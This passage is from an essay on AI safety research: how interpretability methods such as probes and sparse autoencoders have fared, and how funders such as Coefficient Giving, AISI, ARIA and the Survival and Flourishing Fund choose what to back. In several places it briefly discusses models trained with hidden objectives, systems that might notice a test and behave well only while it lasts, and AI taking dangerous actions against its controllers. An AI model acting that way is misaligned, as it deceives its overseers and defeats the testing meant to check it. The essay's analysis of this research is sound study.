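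These failures count more against sparse autoencoders than against the central claim. A linear probe looks for a single direction in the activations, so its success is evidence that the network represents something like harmful intent in a simple form that people can find. The probe does not show how the network computes or uses that direction, so its success supports only the weaker version of the claim. Similarly, Wegener's critics refuted flight from the poles without refuting drift. But drift's supporters already had independent evidence that continents had moved, whereas nobody has comparable evidence that people can understand a whole network.

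Supporters of autoencoders also say that detection is the wrong test. A probe needs labelled examples, so people can build one only for a problem they already know about. An autoencoder needs no labels and might reveal a problem nobody has thought of. Also in March 2025, Anthropic reported an exercise in which its researchers trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams succeeded, using autoencoders among other methods. The fourth had no access to the model's internals or its training data. Because the successful teams could also search the training data, the exercise doesn't show how much the autoencoders contributed.

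The Google DeepMind team agreed that autoencoders could still be useful for exploring a model or finding faults in a dataset. But it made basic research on them a lower priority and suggested that the field had invested too much in them.

### The change of strategy and the results since

In December 2025 *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by team leader Neel Nanda and his colleagues, described a broader change. The team had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely and would work more directly on specific safety problems. It would start with the simplest method that might work. It would measure progress by performance on tasks with a clear result, partly because researchers can easily persuade themselves that an attractive explanation of a network is correct.

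This could be a sensible correction or a retreat, depending on whether complete understanding belongs to what Lakatos called the programme's hard core or to its protective belt. If the core is only that a network's internals contain useful information, the team has replaced a weak method with a better one. If the core is that people can explain most of what a network does, the team has stopped pursuing it, at least for now. Nanda and his colleagues can reasonably say that useful tools matter more than keeping the original aim. But if researchers lower a programme's aims whenever it fails, the programme will be hard to refute.

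Other researchers have kept the ambitious aim but changed the method. In March 2025, Anthropic published diagrams of the steps by which Claude 3.5 Haiku produces some of its answers, made with a tool similar to the sparse autoencoder. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model first represented Texas and then Austin. When the researchers replaced the representation of Texas with one of California, the model answered Sacramento. This result is stronger evidence than a plausible label, because they used the proposed mechanism to predict a specific new answer. But they reported that the method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

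In November 2025 researchers at OpenAI tried to make the network easier to understand from the start by training small language models in which most of the connections have a strength of zero. The parts needed for simple tasks were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. Training this way is much less efficient, so it isn't clear that anyone could build a leading AI system like this.

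In July 2026, Anthropic added work on verbalizable representations, which are internal states that can be put into words. Descriptions in words would be much easier to use than millions of latents, but they can be fluent and wrong. They could be checked as in the Dallas experiment, by changing the internal state and seeing whether the behaviour changes as the description implies. For safety, the check would also have to work when a model has been trained to hide something. Three months is too short to judge how much this work will add.

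Mechanistic interpretability has the better record of the two programmes on Lakatos's test, because researchers have repeatedly and correctly predicted the effect of changing a network's internals. Sparse autoencoders looked progressive in 2023 and 2024, but by the end of 2025 simpler methods had outperformed them on several practical tasks, and some of the proposed improvements were repairs to known faults. The wider programme still looks progressive, though mostly in small or carefully chosen cases.

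It is too early to judge the ambitious claim. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and a supporter of the claim, wrote in April 2025 that the company aimed for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in a model by 2027. Companies might reach that goal with probes and other simple tools, which would show that interpretability is useful but not that anyone can explain how a whole network works.

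## Whether funders should back speculative AI safety research

Funders must decide whether to back these programmes long before anyone can know whether the programmes' ambitious claims are true. Four funders publish enough about their funding to show how they choose, and ARIA, a British government agency, also explains in detail a decision to withdraw funding.

### What four funders do now

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, is by far the largest funder of AI safety research. Its money comes mainly from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. According to *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (Coefficient Giving, 2026), it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026. *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Berger, 2026) puts its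 2025 giving to all causes at over $1 billion, so its AI safety funding in 2026 may be about as large as its total giving in 2025.

The head of this grantmaking says it increased mainly because AI that transforms society may arrive within the next few years, and because new donors may soon enter the field, so organisations should start growing now to use that money well. Coefficient Giving has also made decisions faster. A typical grant needs active approval from only one person besides the investigator. Twelve days after the first conversation, it approved $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, who is setting up an institute to draw top mathematicians into AI safety. Its largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving.

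MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety* mentions written assessments of a possible project's importance (how much the problem matters), neglectedness (how few people work on it) and tractability (how much progress more work would bring). Coefficient Giving also announced in February 2026 that it was winding down its Forecasting Fund, according to a notice on its *Request for Proposals*.

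The totals do not separate out spending on speculative alignment research. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* counted only about $12 million of technical alignment and oversight projects from Open Philanthropy in 2024, about a fourteenth of the $168 million. Transformer is a news outlet funded by Coefficient Giving, and the two figures cover different categories, but the gap is a reason not to treat all safety funding as funding for speculative research.

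The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, launched its Alignment Project in July 2025 with over £15 million from governments, companies and charities. AISI's *Our priority research areas* sets out two questions, and each project has to address one of them: how to stop AI systems from taking dangerous actions even if they try to, or how to design systems that do not try. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes how it chose from more than 800 applications. AISI judged each one on relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's capability, then asked 101 applicants for full proposals, which went to expert reviewers and a moderation board. It funded 60. By the announcement on 20 February 2026 (UK government, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, 2026), the fund had grown to £27 million,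 or about £450,000 a project.

AISI then promised a second round for summer 2026. It now says in *The Alignment Project* that it is unlikely to run a similar programme this year, though it expects to offer other academic grants. It gives no reason there.

ARIA, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, has explained its changes of plan much more fully. It wants programmes that could change what people think is possible, could bring very large social and economic returns, and probably would not succeed without its help. Its Safeguarded AI programme has £59 million and runs from mid-2024 to the end of 2027. The programme aims to have AI systems produce software and control systems, along with mathematical proofs that these meet stated safety requirements.

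The plan included paying a team to develop specialised machine learning for this work in 2026 and 2027. ARIA's *TA2 Phase 2 programme solicitation call* (2025) set a deadline of 1 October 2025 for applications, but ARIA abandoned the selection. The programme's director, David Dalrymple, wrote in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general AI models had improved faster than he had expected. He now thought that many of the abilities he needed would "come online soon by default", and that he would probably have selected no team. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for the team to tools for writing and checking proofs.

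ARIA later dropped a second call, for trials in physical systems, and turned to cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* attributes the change to a failed assumption that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available, which they did. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, adds that countries now seem less likely to agree in time to release powerful AI only through a verified "gatekeeper". ARIA was unusually clear about what it had assumed and when the assumption failed. But these assumptions were about companies and governments, so their failure is not evidence about whether the mathematics will work.

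The Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor is Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, is much smaller and has the most unusual method. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $34.33 million of recommended grants, well above the $10 million to $20 million it had planned. Twelve evaluators each estimated how much good additional money would do for each applicant at different levels of funding, and Tallinn made similar estimates for how far to rely on each evaluator. The method resembles that of Peirce's surveyor, who spends each extra dollar where it adds the most.

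A project can be funded without the evaluators agreeing on it. They worked in three groups, one specialising in using AI to strengthen human freedom. The six evaluators in the main group gave nothing to a project on algorithm design at AFFINE, the agent foundations organisation where Demski works. The three in the freedom group gave it $64,000, and it ended with $79,000. A committee that needed a majority might have rejected it.

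The sums for agent foundations are small, though. AFFINE received $244,000 for two projects, the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory received $140,000, and John Wentworth received $258,000. Together these grants make up just under 2 per cent of the round, although some other grantees do similar theoretical work. For 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund planned to give $20 million to $40 million, including separate rounds for climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement.

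The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest of rough estimates, lists funders that together expect to give about $1.8 billion to AI safety in 2026. Coefficient Giving accounts for more than half of that, even though some money may be counted twice. No foundation ever provided such a large share of geology's funding. Coefficient Giving is close enough to Kitcher's fictional philosopher-monarch that its views about which programmes are promising will partly determine which ones exist.

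### Easy work and neglected work

Wentworth thinks funders already favour the wrong research. In *The Field of AI Alignment*, he compares the field to a drunk who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because the light is better there.

His main explanation is selection. He imagines two new researchers, Alice and Bob. Alice works on how to get an AI to reveal what it knows, even when its answers could mislead people. After a few months she understands why the problem is hard, correctly sees that she is getting nowhere, and leaves for another subject. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides to help a person judge an answer. He gets some small results, which encourage him, and his funders renew his grant. It is easy to see that Bob has produced something, but hard to measure whether his work will help prevent a catastrophe. If this happens often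 enough, most of the field ends up doing what is easy, without anyone choosing this.

Wentworth also thinks that researchers flinch from hard problems. They see no way to start, turn to a simpler version, and then find a reason why it is useful. He blames recruitment for much of this, and thinks the field needs people with roughly the technical ability of a postdoctoral physicist, working in a community of their own.

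He acknowledges that he is assuming most alignment research is of this kind, and leaves the evidence to other posts. He also raises money for the kind of work he thinks is neglected. The selection argument is still good, because it depends only on the premise that output is easier to measure than importance. Similarly, in geology, an American stratigrapher could publish a useful map every year, while someone who worked on the strength of the mantle might have had nothing to publish for a long time.

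But the argument gives no reason to think that Alice's approach would have succeeded with more money. A programme may lack results because its problem is hard or because its central idea is wrong, and a funder who stops asking for results will keep funding both kinds. Wentworth also allows that the easy problems might be the right ones. Blackett's magnetometer did more to support drift than most theorising, and some of Bob's tools may prove useful in the same way.

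Neglect is a second argument for funding speculative programmes. *The importance of considering speculative ideas*, from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, argues that strange ideas are more likely to be unduly neglected, so an extra person working on them may achieve more. Its main example is pandemics. In 2017 the philosopher William MacAskill urged the first minister of Scotland to prepare for one and was laughed at. People tell this story only because the pandemic came, so it has the same weakness as Wegener's. Neglect makes an extra researcher more valuable only if the idea had a reasonable chance of success.

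### Fields that are hard to stop, and research that does harm

Research may be harder to stop than to start. Once people earn their living from a line of work, they have reasons to defend it, and they are often the only ones who understand it well enough to judge it. This would weaken the common argument that funders should keep a doubtful programme alive for now because stopping research is easier than starting it.

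Close ties between funders and researchers make this worse. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes a field where the two often share offices, friends and homes, and where research concentrates on a few ideas. One critic it quotes, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, attributes the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability partly to the sentiments of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. That is one rival's opinion, but the danger is real. If a few grantmakers like a programme, students will train in it, and the number of people working on it will then look like independent evidence that it is promising.

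Organisations do sometimes end research they have backed, as MIRI did with its agent foundations team. ARIA, however, cancelled funding calls before any new team had won money, and let the existing projects on physical applications run to their planned end. A funder who wants to be able to stop should therefore set an end date and a condition for renewal at the start, when nobody yet depends on the grant.

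A more serious objection is that some safety research may make a catastrophe more likely. Companies hold back products that fail in alarming ways, and safety research makes such failures rarer. If it removes the visible failures but leaves a hidden one, a company may release a dangerous system it would otherwise have held back.

Safety research can increase risk if it persuades a company to release a system it would otherwise have held back. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company will release a system only if it puts the risk of catastrophe below 10 per cent. Without further research, it estimates the risk at 20 per cent and waits. Research lowers its estimate to 8 per cent, but the true risk falls only from 25 per cent to 15. The company releases the system, so the research has led to a 15 per cent risk where there would have been none. If the company would have released the system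 anyway, the research has cut the risk from 25 per cent to 15. A funder who doesn't know which is true can multiply 25 per cent by the chance that the company would have released the system anyway. The research reduces risk only if the result is above 15 per cent, which means that chance must be above 60 per cent.

This calculation leaves out the system's benefits and what the company would have done while it waited. In a competitive industry the chance of release is probably high, which favours doing the research. Much of the harm in the calculation comes from overconfidence, because the company would have waited if it had known that the true risk was still 15 per cent. Research that exposes hidden faults is therefore safer to fund than research that mainly makes a system look well behaved.

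The objection also applies differently to theory and to work on current products. Companies have commercial reasons to stop their chatbots from misbehaving, so a donor who funds that work may only replace money the company would have spent. A general theory of agents would be useful to everyone, and no single company has much reason to pay for it. A grant for that theory is more likely to fund research that nobody else would have done. If the research does harm, though, the grant is also more likely to have caused it.

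### A deadline that drift did not have

Neither Wentworth nor these funders base their case on continental drift, and the analogy holds only in part. The most obvious difference is that geologists lost decades by neglecting drift but could still measure the continents in 1960. A method for controlling very capable AI may be worth little if it arrives after someone has built a system that needs it.

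Nobody knows when that will be. The head of Coefficient Giving's AI safety grantmaking takes seriously the possibility that it is only a few years away, but is uncertain about such projections and thinks most of the work is worth doing even if it takes much longer. According to Transformer, many people expect superintelligent AI to disrupt or destroy humanity within a decade. Such forecasts are hard to compare because "transformative" and "superintelligent" AI are different things and might arrive years apart.

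Suppose that researchers succeed at a yearly rate *s* of about 4 per cent, and that the deadline arrives at a constant yearly rate *d*, so that its average distance is known but its date is not. The chance that success comes first is *s*/(*s* + *d*). If a slow programme needs ten years of groundwork before it can succeed, this chance is multiplied by e^(−10*d*), the chance that the deadline has not arrived by then.

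| Average time to the deadline | Success possible from the start | Ten years of groundwork needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 17% | 2% |
| 25 years | 50% | 34% |
| 50 years | 67% | 55% |

If the average time until transformative AI is five years, the need for groundwork nearly destroys the programme's value. MIRI's leaders saw agent foundations in roughly this way. If the average is 25 years, the need for groundwork reduces the value by only a third. A funder who considers the two cases equally likely should give the slow programme an 18 per cent chance, nearly all of which comes from the longer case. A single best guess about the date is therefore a poor basis for choosing what to fund. Coefficient Giving has one team planning for transformative AI within a few years, while its other teams spread their work across different possible dates.

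When there is a deadline, postponing slow research also makes it less likely to succeed. In the 25-year case, starting five years late reduces the chance of success of a programme that needs ten years of groundwork from 34 to 27 per cent. The deadline is therefore a reason both to favour quick projects and to start slow ones at once. Which reason is stronger depends on how much good the slow programme would do if there were time.

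Under Shaw's distinction, a deadline makes speculative AI safety research urgent science, for which reviewers should rank proposals instead of drawing lots. But the urgency does not make reviewers better at prediction.

### No settled theory and no clear verdict

Geologists who rejected drift could still rely on fixism, which explained a great deal, and much of what fixists mapped remained useful after their theory failed. Alignment has no comparable theory. Engineers have methods that make current systems behave fairly well, but there is no accepted account of when those methods will keep working.

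This makes spreading money across programmes more attractive than it was for drift. In the earlier example of ten researchers and two theories, one of the two had to be true and the favourite had a 95 per cent chance, so the best division raised the chance of success by only two percentage points over putting everyone on the favourite. Suppose instead that there are five approaches to alignment, each with a 10 per cent chance of being the one that works, and a 50 per cent chance that none does. With the same diminishing returns, the chance of success is 10 per cent if all ten researchers work on a single approach and 32 per cent if two work on each.

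The advantage disappears if an approach needs a large team before it produces anything. That is presumably part of the case for a grant as large as Resolution's, which is more than four times the whole Survival and Flourishing Fund round of 2025. A large organisation can pursue several ideas, so the money may be less concentrated than it looks, but its teams may all be making the same mistake if its leaders share a view of the problem.

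Without a settled theory, it is also harder to judge how well any programme is doing. Geologists could test drift on problems that troubled its rivals, such as the evidence of past glaciation in India. Alignment researchers disagree about which problems matter most, so one group's benchmark is often a problem that another group would say was chosen because it is easy to study rather than important.

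Evidence also settled the dispute over drift. Sceptics could look at the magnetic profile from the *Eltanin* and change their minds, and measuring the continents did not change how they behaved. A safety method, by contrast, has to work on systems more capable than those available for testing, and such a system might notice a test and behave well only while it lasts. Researchers disagree about how much they can learn from present systems. At one extreme is the view that a method that works on today's models will probably work on their successors, which makes alignment an ordinary experimental science. At the other is the view that success today is no evidence that a method will work on a system that can outwit its designers.

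Researchers can test a safety method by training a model to hide something and seeing whether the method finds it. They can also check whether the method gets worse as models grow. Failing such a test is strong evidence against a method, but passing is weaker evidence for it, because the first system that matters may differ from the test models in ways nobody has reproduced.

ARIA's approach avoids part of this problem. A small, trusted program can check a mathematical proof no matter how clever the system that wrote it was. However, the proof covers only the stated requirements and the model of the world behind them. As Ammann acknowledges, people then have to trust those assumptions. Jeffreys's calculations were also sound, given his assumptions about rock.

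The lack of a verdict matters more for accepting a method than for pursuing it. Geologists who wrongly accepted drift would have drawn some inaccurate maps, but a company that wrongly accepts a safety method may release an AI system it cannot control. So the more lenient a funder is about which methods to support, the more firmly it should refuse to treat its support as evidence that a method is ready to use.

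### When machines make research cheaper

Du Toit needed a sea voyage to compare two sets of rocks, but AI systems are now reducing the cost of much alignment research, particularly programming and formal mathematics. Ammann cites a test in which an AI model rebuilt a 16,000-line software toolkit, a task estimated to take a human engineer 2 to 17 weeks.

By Peirce's reasoning, unlikely ideas become worth testing when tests are cheap. If the cost of an experiment falls from £100,000 to £5,000, it can be worth running with a twentieth of the previous chance of success, for the same possible gain. Many speculative proposals that were not worth funding in 2023 may therefore be worth funding now, but only if their cost came from work that machines can do.

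ARIA drew a different conclusion from the same trend. It stopped paying for abilities that it expected AI companies to supply anyway. That was sensible for machine learning, which companies have strong reasons to improve. The same argument would be a weak one for cutting funding for work that companies have no reason to do, or for deciding what to prove. In agent foundations, a machine that finds proofs quickly would help greatly with a stated conjecture, but somebody would still have to decide whether the definitions describe anything like a real AI system.

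According to Wentworth, one excuse people make for working on easier problems is that future AI will solve the hard ones. They might be right, but people would still have to judge the AI's answers, which would take some of the understanding they had hoped to get from it. Automating research also speeds up AI development, which leaves less time for safety work, so a funder can't assume that automation favours safety.

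### Questions for a grant-maker

Each of the positions on pursuit can be turned into something to ask about a proposal.

| Position | Question |
|---|---|
| Drift's critics | Does the worst known problem rule out every version of the programme, or only the present one? |
| Lakatos | What has it predicted that was not already known, and was the prediction right? |
| Laudan | How quickly is it solving problems, given how few or many people work on it? |
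| Šešelja and Straßer | How good could it become, and do its researchers have a plan for the worst problem? |
| Peirce, Duerr and Fischer | What would people learn if it failed, and what else could the money buy? |
| Kitcher | How many people already work on it, and what would one more add? |
| The deadline argument | Could useful results arrive in time, and in which forecasts? |
| The harm argument | Could it lead to the release of a system that is less safe than it looks? |
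| The difficulty of stopping | What result would end the funding, and who would judge it? |

One of the 60 projects AISI funded is a good test case. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli, at Stanford, are studying the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a network's internal numbers during training. Many settings of those numbers can fit the training data, and nobody can say in advance which one an ordinary optimiser will reach. Silverstein and G. Bruno De Luca developed an alternative, Energy Conserving Descent, which is designed to behave according to a known probability distribution. The project will test it at a meaningful scale, then examine whether this predictability can be used to steer training towards aligned solutions.

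The programme's worst anomaly is that predicting where training will end doesn't show which outcomes are safe. Two networks might fit the data equally well but pursue different goals, and the distribution may not separate them. The researchers suggest that aligned solutions may be more complex than misaligned ones. If that is wrong, this route to alignment fails, but other versions of the programme remain open, because the optimiser could still make training more predictable and someone might find another way to tell the solutions apart.

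A grant-maker could not put much weight on the record, because the grant would fund the decisive test at scale. Laudan's rate of progress would be no more informative for so new a method. The plan is a better guide. The applicants would first test whether the method works in modern networks, then whether predictability gives control, and the first step would be informative even if the method failed. The plan is less detailed on how anyone would recognise an aligned solution, and a reviewer should press the applicants on that.

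The project does well on Kitcher's question if it keeps to its purpose. Companies already pay many people to make training faster, so one more would add little. They have less reason to pay someone to study whether training can be steered towards safer goals. Experiments on optimisers take far less time than a general theory of agents would, so some results could arrive in time even if the shorter forecasts are right.

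The project might also do harm, because it will test whether a change to the network's design makes training faster and improves performance. If it does, every AI developer can use the change, even if the attempt at steering fails. The project would then be fairly certain to advance capabilities, while its benefit to safety would still be speculative. This is a reason to do the steering experiment early, on small networks built so that the researchers know which solutions are the bad ones. It is not enough to reject the proposal, since companies look for such improvements anyway and one grant is unlikely to change the pace much.

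Given these answers, the project deserves a grant within AISI's range of £50,000 to £1 million, but not yet a sum like Resolution's. Before paying, the funder and the researchers could agree that a second grant will depend on the results of the small experiment. If the researchers can predict where training will end but cannot shift it away from the bad solutions more often than an ordinary optimiser does, later work on the method should compete for funding as training research rather than alignment research.
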